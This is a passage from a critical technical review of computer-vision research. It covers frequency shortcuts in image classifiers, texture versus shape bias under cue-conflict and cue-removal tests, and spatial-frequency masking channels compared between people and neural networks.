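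The better results on photographs do not show that shortcuts help, because some classes are easier than others, and models are more likely to recognize an easy class both in filtered images and in a new set of photographs. The reversal on ImageNet-R is stronger evidence, because ease alone would not explain why the same classes became the harder ones. But with larger maps that kept between 8% and 22% of the spectrum, the models generally did about equally well on both groups in ImageNet-R.

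A model with many shortcut classes also does not necessarily perform poorly on new data overall. CCT had the most shortcut classes, yet it scored 58% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49% for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut does little harm if the model also learns other features of the class.

### How a test can flatter a model

Testing a model on new pictures overstates its ability if they still contain the shortcut, as new horse pictures with the source tag would. To examine this, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT in 2023. It has ten classes of 70 pictures, such as drawings, paintings and pictures of toys, and each class is a counterpart of one in ImageNet-10. For example, fishing vessels replace container ships and share some of their texture, while horses replace zebras and have a similar shape but no stripes. A network trained on ImageNet-10 scores a point when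 it gives a counterpart the original class's label, such as "zebra" for a horse.

The plain ResNet-18 scored 37% on average, 43% on fishing vessels and 3% on horses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut for ships made the network appear to generalise when it did not, and that the shortcut for zebras prevented it from learning the animal's shape.

The argument is sound in principle, but these results support it only weakly. With images filtered through the container-ship map, ResNet-18 gave the ship label to 21% of the fishing vessels and 34% of the other pictures, so the retained frequencies did not help it pick out the vessels. The horse test is also odd because it counts "zebra" as the correct answer, so a person who recognised the horse would fail it too. The network also confidently labelled a picture of someone in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, which is better evidence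 that it depends heavily on stripes.

The same caution applies to the 2025 maps. Wang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 labelled 27% of the unfiltered tabby cats as Siamese cats, but 89% after filtering, and they take this as evidence that the shortcut is present in the new pictures. Filtering with the map may instead make the network label almost any picture as a Siamese cat. Something similar happened in 2023, when the network trained with stylised pictures gave that label to 93% of the filtered tabby cats and 74% of all the other filtered pictures.

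### Larger models and data augmentation

Larger models did not reliably avoid shortcuts. In the 2023 tests, ResNet-50 did not show the zebra shortcut found in ResNet-18, but it had a new one for airliners. The older method may also have missed a zebra shortcut in ResNet-50. When Wang and colleagues filtered the images with maps from the hierarchical search, ResNet-50 recognised 78% of the zebras, compared with 16% with the old map.

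Shortcuts can also carry over between architectures. Wang and colleagues tested a ViT-B transformer on pictures filtered through the maps of the ResNet-18 trained with stylised pictures. The transformer recognised 92% of the container ships and mislabelled 25% of the other pictures as container ships. Its rates for Siamese cats were 82% and 22%. Both models had trained on the same classes, so the results suggest that some of the patterns come from the data rather than from one kind of network.

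Data augmentation often replaced one shortcut with another. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Training on stylised pictures weakened the container-ship shortcut but introduced a strong one for Siamese cats. AutoAugment weakened both the zebra and container-ship shortcuts, but it also lowered accuracy on the unfiltered test pictures from 92% to 86%.

### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

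One way to weaken a shortcut is to make its frequencies appear in other classes too. *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) filtered some training pictures through the dominant frequency map of a different class. For example, a picture of a dog might pass through the map for trucks but keep the label "dog", so the truck frequencies no longer reliably indicate a truck. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a broader family of methods that add training examples to break the link between a misleading cue and the label.

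When half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were treated in this way, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.4% on corrupted pictures and stayed at about 92% on clean ones. AugMix alone reached 83.5% on the corrupted pictures, and the two methods together reached 84.6%. Against the fast gradient sign method with ε = 4/255, accuracy rose from 54% to 61%. These gains in robustness don't show whether the network had fewer shortcuts. The maps also came from the test pictures, so a little information about the test set entered the training.

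He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, altered the spectrum continually during training. They started from an equation by Pinson and colleagues for how a convolution kernel learns:

d|Rⱼ|²/dt = c · |Rⱼ|² · |Φⱼ| · (s − a)

Here Rⱼ is the kernel's response to frequency j, and Φⱼ is the strength of that frequency in one of the main patterns that distinguish the classes. s is the strength of the whole pattern in the data, a is how much of that strength the network has learned so far, and c is a constant. The current response appears on the right side of the equation, so growth compounds. If one frequency is twice as strong in the pattern as another, the kernel's squared response to it grows a hundredfold in the time the squared response to the other grows tenfold. Changing the spectrum of the training data should therefore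 change which frequencies the network learns to use.

One part of He and colleagues' method changes the amplitudes of low frequencies in the direction that most increases the network's error, and the other tends to delete the frequencies to which the network is currently most sensitive. He and colleagues measured the results with the 2023 test, averaging the two rates over all ten classes of ImageNet-10.

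| Training of ResNet-18 | Average true-positive rate | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Stylised pictures | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Low-frequency changes only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| Deletion only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| Both parts | 21.2% | 3.0% |

Only the combination reduced both the true-positive and false-positive rates. He and colleagues say that AugMix and stylised pictures lead to more shortcuts, but only the false-positive rate supports this, because the true-positive rate fell in both cases. Averages can also hide a strong shortcut. For example, the 25.0% average for stylised pictures includes the 98% for Siamese cats.

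The combined method also improved performance on new image styles. On PACS, where a network trains on one of four styles, such as photographs or sketches, and is tested on the other three, average accuracy rose from 46% to 68%, though one competing method reached 70%. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an effective way to locate frequency shortcuts directly, and that the reliability of the 2023 measure is still untested.

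### Is a sufficient set also the one in use?

A high true-positive rate doesn't show that the frequencies in the map determine the network's answer when the other 95% are present. Wang and colleagues note that a model may use other information besides a strong shortcut.

The search also returns the best of several thousand masks. In trials on CIFAR-10, the average true-positive rate rose as the search tried more masks, before levelling off. The rate therefore shows how well a network can do with a favourable selection of frequencies, and a typical selection of the same size would do worse. (The search picks its masks on training pictures and measures the rate on test pictures, so the masks do at least work on pictures that played no part in choosing them.)

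Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 also found different sets of frequencies. For aeroplanes, these sets left similar strip-like patterns in different orientations. If several sets are each sufficient, none of them is strictly necessary, and the shortcut may be better described as a kind of visual pattern than as a fixed list of frequencies.

The window screen was the only class above the 90% threshold for ResNet-18. The network recognised 66% of the unfiltered pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model relies predominantly on the few frequencies in the map. But the unfiltered pictures contain those frequencies too, so the network would have done equally well on both sets if nothing else had affected its answers. Its lower score on the unfiltered pictures suggests that the other frequencies often led it to choose a different label, perhaps that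 of something behind the screen.

A more direct test of whether the network relies on the frequencies in the map would be to delete them, keep the other 95%, and check whether the network still recognises the class. The pictures would still look unfamiliar, however.

### When is a texture a legitimate cue?

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails under more challenging conditions, so whether a texture qualifies depends on which conditions matter. A window screen is a fine mesh, so a network that recognises it by a regular grid is arguably using the right feature. Stripes are likewise a good way to tell a zebra from a horse. Relying on them could fail on a cartoon zebra, but a program that sorts wildlife photographs may never be given one.

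In some fields, the model is supposed to use fine texture, and coarse structure is misleading. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the classification of fabrics, types of ground and microscope images of tissue, as well as the detection of AI-generated pictures. They use a stricter definition than Wang and colleagues. A low-frequency shortcut exists if the model's accuracy depends mostly on a few low frequencies and removing low frequencies from both the training and the test pictures raises accuracy on ordinary test data. Meeting the second condition shows that the cue was keeping the network from learning something better.

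All four tasks met both conditions, with gains of up to 10 percentage points for ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 84% to 88% on the tissue images, but by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. Two other datasets, of galaxies and satellite images, failed the second condition because accuracy fell by about one point, even though the models depended heavily on low frequencies.

To measure that dependence, Şirin and colleagues removed one frequency component at a time from the test pictures. This comes closer than the maps do to testing whether a component is necessary. In the ground pictures, removing the lowest component lowered performance by 28 points. In the transform they used, this component is the average brightness of each colour channel. Removing it from the test pictures alone makes them look very different from the training pictures, so some of the drop may come from that difference.

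They also report gains of up to 40 points on pictures with simulated fog. But fog mainly affects low frequencies, and they filtered the pictures after adding the fog, so the filter removed much of it. A fairer test used photographs of everyday objects against backgrounds that the network had not trained on. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8 points in one case and 4 in another.

Among large pretrained models, removing low frequencies from the ground pictures improved DINOv2 by up to 1.5 points, made little difference to DINOv3 at first, and sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy. Şirin and colleagues retrained only a final layer on top of these models, so the rest of each model could not adapt to the filtered pictures. They present removing low frequencies as a way to diagnose shortcuts and leave the best way of preventing them to future work.

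### Have people seen the filtered pictures?

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which people classify pictures filtered through dominant frequency maps. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote that people would not classify images using only the textures, shapes or colours left after filtering, but they supported this with example pictures and did not measure it.

The closest evidence comes from *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), which reduced CIFAR-10 pictures to small subsets of their pixels. Convolutional networks classified these subsets with very high accuracy, while people struggled. Human accuracy closely followed the share of pixels left visible (R² = 0.94).

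Removing pixels leaves scattered dots in their original places, whereas filtering with a frequency map leaves a complete picture made of fewer gratings. People might do just as badly with the lines left by a container-ship map, but they could do better with a map that preserves the coarse shape of a cat. To test this, an experimenter would have to show people the same filtered pictures, offer the same ten labels, and calculate their true-positive and false-positive rates.

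## Is texture bias a reliance on high frequencies?

Most of the frequency shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found in ImageNet models correspond to texture. This seems to fit an older claim that image classifiers recognise objects by their texture, whereas people use shape. But the main experiment behind that claim set texture against shape and did not vary spatial frequency, so it does not show that a preference for texture is a preference for high spatial frequencies.

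### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which applies the surface patterns of one picture to another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

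The full test combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories. This produced 1,280 pictures, of which 80 have a shape and a texture from the same category and so don't count. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The result is a single number:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of pictures that an observer labels by shape and T the number labelled by texture. Any other answer drops out. People had a shape bias of 96%. The four networks in the main comparison had 43% (AlexNet), 31% (GoogLeNet), 22% (ResNet-50) and 17% (VGG-16).

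The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%.

### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias does not measure how many pictures an observer gets right by either cue. The following counts are based on an example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Suppose one model labels 960 of the 1,200 pictures by shape and 240 by texture. Another labels 96 by shape and 24 by texture, and gets the remaining 1,080 wrong. Both have a shape bias of 80%.

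The ratio can also rise while a model gets worse at recognising shapes. If a model goes from 300 shape answers and 500 texture answers to 240 and 60, its shape bias rises from 38% to 80%. Wolff and colleagues write that a model could score highly by getting a few shapes right and answering nonsense everywhere else, an objection they credit to *Quantifying the quality of shape and texture representations in deep neural network models* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024).

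Other choices also affect the measured shape bias. ImageNet networks have 1,000 labels, but the test restricts their answers to 16. Kim and colleagues report that, averaged over many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, 20% of answers match the shape and 30% the texture under this restriction. With all 1,000 labels available, the figures are 4% and 21%. By my arithmetic, these averages would give a shape bias of 40% with 16 labels and 16% with 1,000. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but normally reports the median over categories, so its values may differ from those calculated from pooled answers.

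The pictures give texture an advantage because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) masked out the background texture, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as training on stylised pictures had raised it on the standard test. A measure of how well a network represents shape should not depend so heavily on what surrounds the object.

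### Where newer models stand

The values below come from Wolff and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues, and Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024). In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, the last group gave the test to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The models chose from a list of the 16 categories.

| Observer | Kind | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
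| Imagen | Image generator used as a classifier | 99% |
| People | | 96% |
| ViT-22B | Very large vision transformer | 87% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | Vision-language model | 74% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Vision-language model | 68% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Vision-language model | 64% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | Transformer trained to match pictures with text | 60% |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 48% |
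| ResNet-50 | Convolutional network of the original test | 22% |

The shape-bias ratio can mislead when models differ in accuracy. InstructBLIP has a higher shape bias than InternVL-Chat, but it recognised the shape in only 53% of all pictures, compared with about 61% for InternVL-Chat. This is because InstructBLIP named either the shape or the texture in 72% of the pictures, while InternVL-Chat did so in 89%. GPT-4V's position is also hard to interpret because it declined to answer about a tenth of the questions.

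The wording of the question also affects shape bias. Prompts found by an automated search moved InternVL-Chat's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. Instructions have a similar effect on people, whose shape bias fell only to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape and name the texture.

These vision-language models all date from 2023 and early 2024, and there seems to be no comparable survey of later models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding a vision model's training with language made it rely much more on shape, but the paper used a different set of conflict pictures, so its results can't be added to the table.

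### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (September 2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged the original conclusion. They pointed out that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and that people clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Their main objection was that a forced choice shows which cue is more conspicuous, but a model may depend heavily on the less conspicuous one.

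They therefore took ordinary photographs and suppressed one kind of information at a time:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges.
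- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. Participants again saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, but now they chose from written names and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on altered pictures as a share of accuracy on intact ones.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
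|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The difference between the two ResNet-50s shows that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The features that networks use also depend on the subject of the images. Smoothing hurt ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs much more than those trained on everyday objects, and most of those trained on medical images depended strongly on colour.

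The 28% is striking because each piece of a 6 × 6 grid is 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture, so a network that needed only texture should have still performed well. But comparisons between columns are less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, taken with nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Comparing observers within a column avoids this problem, and the older network does look more dependent on texture than people are. Smoothing removed about 20% of the network's accuracy and 2% of people's.

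Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew only these borders onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the borders alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the borders and 35% with shuffling. So false edges can't explain the whole effect, but they may explain a good part of ResNet-50's drop.

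Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shape, texture and colour depend on one another and that no filter isolates any of them perfectly. Smoothed pictures keep some texture, and shuffled pictures keep some shape. They note that some modern training methods, such as blanking out squares of the picture, resemble the shuffling and may have prepared networks trained with them for it.

The closest thing to a published reply is from Kim and colleagues, who object that the study does not fully account for low-level texture cues and still relies on ratios. The first objection is fair, because the filter leaves a lot of texture. The second seems weaker to me, because the study divides a model's accuracy by its own accuracy on intact pictures, which is quite different from dividing shape answers by texture answers, and it also reports the intact accuracies. Kim and colleagues instead show shape and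 texture in separate pictures, keep all 1,000 labels available, and score each cue by how high the model ranks the correct label.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. A network can label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise most cats whose fur is smooth, because smooth fur doesn't contradict the cat's outline. The results support the claim that older ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave texture more weight than people do, but count against the stronger claim that texture was nearly all those networks used.

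### Texture can be coarse and shape can be fine

Neither experiment measured a frequency profile. Burgert and colleagues include high frequencies in their definition of texture, and one of their two texture measures is the share of energy above 11 cycles per image. That cutoff is far below the 28 to 56 cycles per image that people use to recognize objects in photographs, so much of what this measure counts as texture is not especially fine.

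Geirhos and colleagues define texture differently, as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. This definition doesn't limit the scale. Their texture images for man-made objects showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. Eight bottles across a picture form a pattern that repeats at 8 cycles per image, so a network that answers "bottle" may be relying on a low frequency even though the test counts its answer as texture.

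Shape has the opposite complication, which silhouettes and line drawings make clear. Along a line that crosses the edge of a silhouette, brightness changes in a single step. The amplitudes in a step fall as 1/f and its power as 1/f², so the energy in the octave from f to 2f is proportional to

∫ (1/f²) df = 1/(2f).

This halves with every octave. A thin drawn line is a narrow pulse of brightness, whose power is about the same at all frequencies until the stripes become as fine as the line. Up to that point, the energy in the octave from f to 2f is proportional to its width, f, so it doubles with every octave.

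| Picture | Cue | Energy in each octave compared with the one below |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Shape | About half |
| Line drawing | Shape | About double |
| Photograph | Shape and texture | About equal |
| Rows of bottles | Texture | Depends on the spacing and detail of the bottles |

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on silhouettes and line drawings. Both show shape without surface texture, but silhouettes contain mostly low frequencies and line drawings mostly high ones. Networks did worse than people on silhouettes and fell further behind on line drawings. If the networks had simply needed high frequencies, they should have done well on line drawings. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because both kinds of picture look very different from the photographs in the training set.

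Local information is different from both texture and high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues also describe networks called BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches and so can't use the overall arrangement of an object. A BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide had the right label among its top five for 86% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A patch that wide fits a full cycle of a grating at 7 cycles per image, which is well within the coarse range.

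Results from trained models separate shape bias from reliance on low frequencies more directly. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary one, but blur harmed it more. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings used to stylise the pictures contained too many high frequencies and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

Gavrikov and colleagues made a second conflict test with 1,200 hybrid images, like those Schyns and Oliva used for scenes. Among answers that matched either of the combined photographs, InternVL-Chat 1.1 followed the low frequencies 34.5% of the time, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B did so 52.4% of the time. Yet InternVL-Chat had the higher shape bias on the original test, 68% against 59%. The 50% mark has no special meaning on the hybrid test because the percentages depend on where the experimenters divided the spectrum, but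 the two models can be compared because they saw the same images. The results show that a model with a stronger shape bias can follow low frequencies less often, but two models are too few to show how common this is.

Texture bias is therefore not the same thing as a reliance on high frequencies, although the two can overlap. Fur, scales and skin are often fine patterns, and Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test pictures raised shape bias in almost every model they tried, which means that many textures in the cue-conflict pictures are fine enough for blur to remove. The shapes in those pictures may be fairly fine as well. Kim and colleagues found that, across many models, accuracy on the "shape" cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings and hardly with accuracy on silhouettes.

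## Do people and models use the same frequencies on the same test?

Two kinds of experiment are more direct than cue-conflict pictures for comparing which frequencies people and models use. In one, people and models name objects in images with noise added in a single frequency band. In the other, researchers measure the faintest pattern each can detect.

### Naming objects through noise

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues gave the same masking test to 14 people and 76 neural networks. Both had to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven. The photographs were grey, 224 pixels wide, and reduced to 20% of their original contrast. The low contrast kept the added noise from pushing many pixels past black or white, which would have changed the noise's frequencies.

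The noise came in seven one-octave bands, at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. It had four strengths, the same in every band, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. A photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.05 after the contrast reduction, so the strongest noise was about three times as strong as such a picture. Because photographs have roughly equal energy in every octave, the noise covered coarse and fine structure about equally well, unlike the equal-strength gratings of Yin and colleagues.

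The participants worked online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On each trial, they clicked on a central cross, saw a picture above 16 labelled buttons, and chose a label with no time limit. After 50 practice trials with feedback, each participant did 1,050 trials without it. The networks classified the same pictures. Subramanian and colleagues averaged each network's probabilities over the ImageNet categories in each of the 16 groups, and took the group with the highest average as its answer.

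For each band, they found the weakest noise that brought accuracy down to 50% and turned it into a score from 0 to 4. The score was 4 if noise of 0.02 was enough, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the band's position, from 0 (coarsest) to 6 (finest), and A is the height of the peak. The centre of the channel is 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image, and its width at half the peak height is about 2.35σ octaves.

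The fit to the averaged human data (A = 4, μ = 4.5, σ = 0.42) gives a channel 1.0 octave wide, running from 28 to 56 cycles per image and centred on 39.6. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, which Subramanian and colleagues summarise as two to four times the human width.

The two ends of that range are less certain than the overall difference. The transformer ViT-B is the narrowest network according to the main text, but the fitted values in the supplement give it a width of 3.5 octaves. The network with a width of 2.3 octaves is an EfficientNet trained by the Noisy Student method, in which one network labels extra photographs for another to learn from. The widest was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the supplement lists it among the networks that could not be tested because they failed to reach 50% accuracy even without noise. Every network in the table of fits still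 has a wider channel than people do.

The fitted curves also show similarities between the networks and people. The table gives each curve's height at the seven bands, calculated from the published fits. A higher number means weaker noise was enough to halve accuracy to 50%.

| Noise band (cycles per image) | People | EfficientNet, Noisy Student | ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
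| 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 28 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 56 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Noise at 28 and 56 cycles per image impaired all four the most. ResNet-50's channel is centred at 39 cycles per image, almost exactly where the human channel is, and most of the other networks' channels are centred between 23 and 57. The networks differ from people mainly on either side of the peak, where noise that doesn't affect people causes the networks to fail.

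### Narrower channels and shape bias

Subramanian and colleagues also measured each network's shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and channel width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks. Adding the centre of the channel and the height of its peak raised this to 51%. People had the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias, which fits the trend.

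This correlation has many possible causes. The networks with high shape bias included vision transformers and very large convolutional networks trained on extra data, and either the size or the data could have changed both measurements. The 76 networks also include many close relatives, such as several sizes of ResNet, so they provide less evidence than 76 unrelated networks would. Subramanian and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to show whether the link is causal. They also report that adversarial training widened the channel.

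### How well does the test measure width?

The human width of 1.0 octave is less precise than it looks. The published fit implies that people scored about 2 at both 28 and 56 cycles per image and about 0 at the other frequencies tested. Two neighbouring points of equal height barely constrain the height or width of the peak between them. A curve with a peak of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass within 0.1 of all seven scores, and so would one with a peak of 6 and a width of 0.8 octaves. This is an inference from the published numbers, but results in the supplement support it. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each participant separately and averaged the results, the width was 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. They preferred the fit to the averaged data because they judged the two sets of results to be similar.

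Noise bands one octave wide are also too coarse to measure the width of a one-octave channel precisely. A channel half an octave wide would still respond to any noise band that overlapped it, so it could produce the same two raised scores. The test can distinguish a one-octave channel from a four-octave one, but probably not from one that is an octave and a half wide.

A bigger problem, which Subramanian and colleagues do not discuss, is that the width depends on how well an observer tolerates noise in general. The scores are steps on a logarithmic scale, and their zero point is simply the strongest noise in the experiment. Suppose that observer A fails at these noise levels:

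| Noise band (cycles per image) | A fails at | A's score | B fails at | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 56 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 112 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.08 | 2 |

Observer B tolerates exactly a quarter as much noise as A in every band, so the two depend on the frequencies in the same proportions. But a bell curve fitted to B's scores is about 3 octaves wide, compared with 1 octave for A, whose scores match the human ones. ResNet-50 tolerated less noise than people even at 28 and 56 cycles per image, so some of its extra width could come from a general weakness with noise. The experiment can't show how much, because people's accuracy never fell to 50% outside the two middle bands.

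*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) raises a related caveat, that the result depends on a fixed accuracy threshold of 50%. A network that scores only 60% without noise falls to that threshold after losing just 10 percentage points. For the networks it covers, the supplement reports very similar channels when accuracy is measured relative to each network's own score without noise. This measure corrects for a low starting accuracy, but not for a low tolerance of noise.

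Small differences in width between networks mean little because the measurements are noisy and the scale is coarse. With about 30 pictures for each combination of band and strength, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Only five scores are possible, so different networks often get the same ones. For example, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 have identical fits to two decimal places.

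The networks may also have been at a disadvantage because they had mostly trained on ordinary colour photographs, not faint grey ones. Subramanian and colleagues found that making the photographs faint and grey reduced the accuracy of the 76 networks very little. They excluded another 12 networks whose accuracy fell below 50%. This check used pictures without noise, though. Faint pictures under strong noise are even less like the training images, so unfamiliarity could still explain some of the failures.

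### What could the participants see?

Subramanian and colleagues did not control how large the pictures appeared on participants' screens. On a typical modern monitor, with about 60 pixels per degree, a 224-pixel picture is 3.7 degrees wide. The centre of the human channel would then be at about 11 cycles per degree, and the finest noise band at 30, where people can see very little. Doubling the picture's width would halve both figures. So people may have been immune to the finest noise because they could hardly see it, whereas a network receives every pixel. Unlimited time could also have helped, because participants could lean back or squint to blur the noise.

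The frequency labels are also uncertain because the supplement places the finest noise between 112 and 224 cycles per image, but a 224-pixel picture can hold at most 112 cycles across its width. If each label marks the top of its band rather than the centre, the human channel would be at about 20 to 40 cycles per image instead of 28 to 56.

Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues extended the test to study object size in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, using 1,050 ImageNet pictures from the 16 categories. They describe the human filter as 1.5 octaves wide, which is closer to the average of the individual fits than to the original figure. The channel for letters shifts with letter size, and if the channel for objects does the same, a single range in cycles per image can't describe human recognition at every viewing distance. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues adapted the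 masking test to brain imaging in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*. They measured responses to noisy photographs along the ventral stream, the series of visual areas the brain uses to recognise objects.

It is also unclear whether a wide channel is a defect. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Peiris, Patel and Murray address the question by comparing networks with ideal observers in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*. A network that uses many frequencies could be making good use of the information in the picture. But an ideal observer that knew which band contained the noise would rely on the other six, so the noise would do it little harm. If a network fails when noise is in any of five of the seven bands, that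 suggests it can't ignore the noisy band. People are not ideal by this standard either, because they fail when noise covers 28 to 56 cycles per image, even though the coarser structure remains visible.

### Masking in larger models

The 76 networks all predate 2024. In *VFA*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to more than 1,200 models, including many versions of CLIP, and compared them with the existing human curve. Larger models tended to have narrower channels. They extended this trend line and predicted that a model would need about 31 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to match the human width of one octave.

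The large version of BEiT-V2, one of their own models, had already passed that mark at a fraction of the size, with roughly 300 million parameters. BEiT-V2 is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, using a visual vocabulary derived from CLIP. After further training on ImageNet-22K, an image collection with about 22,000 categories, the large version had a channel only 0.83 octaves wide. The table shows this model with some of the others, and its last column gives average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs.

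| Observer | Channel width (octaves) | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 96% | 73% |
| BEiT-V2, with ImageNet-22K | 0.83 | 56% | 76% |
| BEiT-V2, without ImageNet-22K | 2.11 | 54% | 73% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.89 | 57% | 69% |
| ViT-L/16, with ImageNet-22K | 3.51 | 54% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, further trained on ImageNet | 3.75 | 47% | 72% |

Neural networks therefore don't always have a wide channel. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to larger models, more data and richer categories. The larger set of categories alone can't be enough, because the ordinary ViT-L/16 was also trained on ImageNet-22K and its channel is 3.5 octaves wide.

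Training on ImageNet-22K narrowed BEiT-V2's channel by more than half, to a human width, but raised its shape bias by only two points, leaving it 40 points below people's. This weakens the idea that narrow channels produce shape bias, although networks with narrower channels did have stronger shape bias in the earlier set.

Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues also found that models with narrower channels did better on the unusual pictures. The correlation was −0.4, which they call strong, but it accounts for only 16% of the variance. Some correlation is expected because twelve of the 17 sets contain pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar changes, so both measurements partly reflect tolerance of noise. Better tolerance could also explain the narrow channels. As a model improves, noise of 0.16 no longer makes it fail in some bands, the scores for those bands drop to 0, and the fitted curve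 narrows towards the middle. Models such as BEiT-V2 may have become more like people in how much noise they tolerate, without any change in the relative importance of the frequencies.

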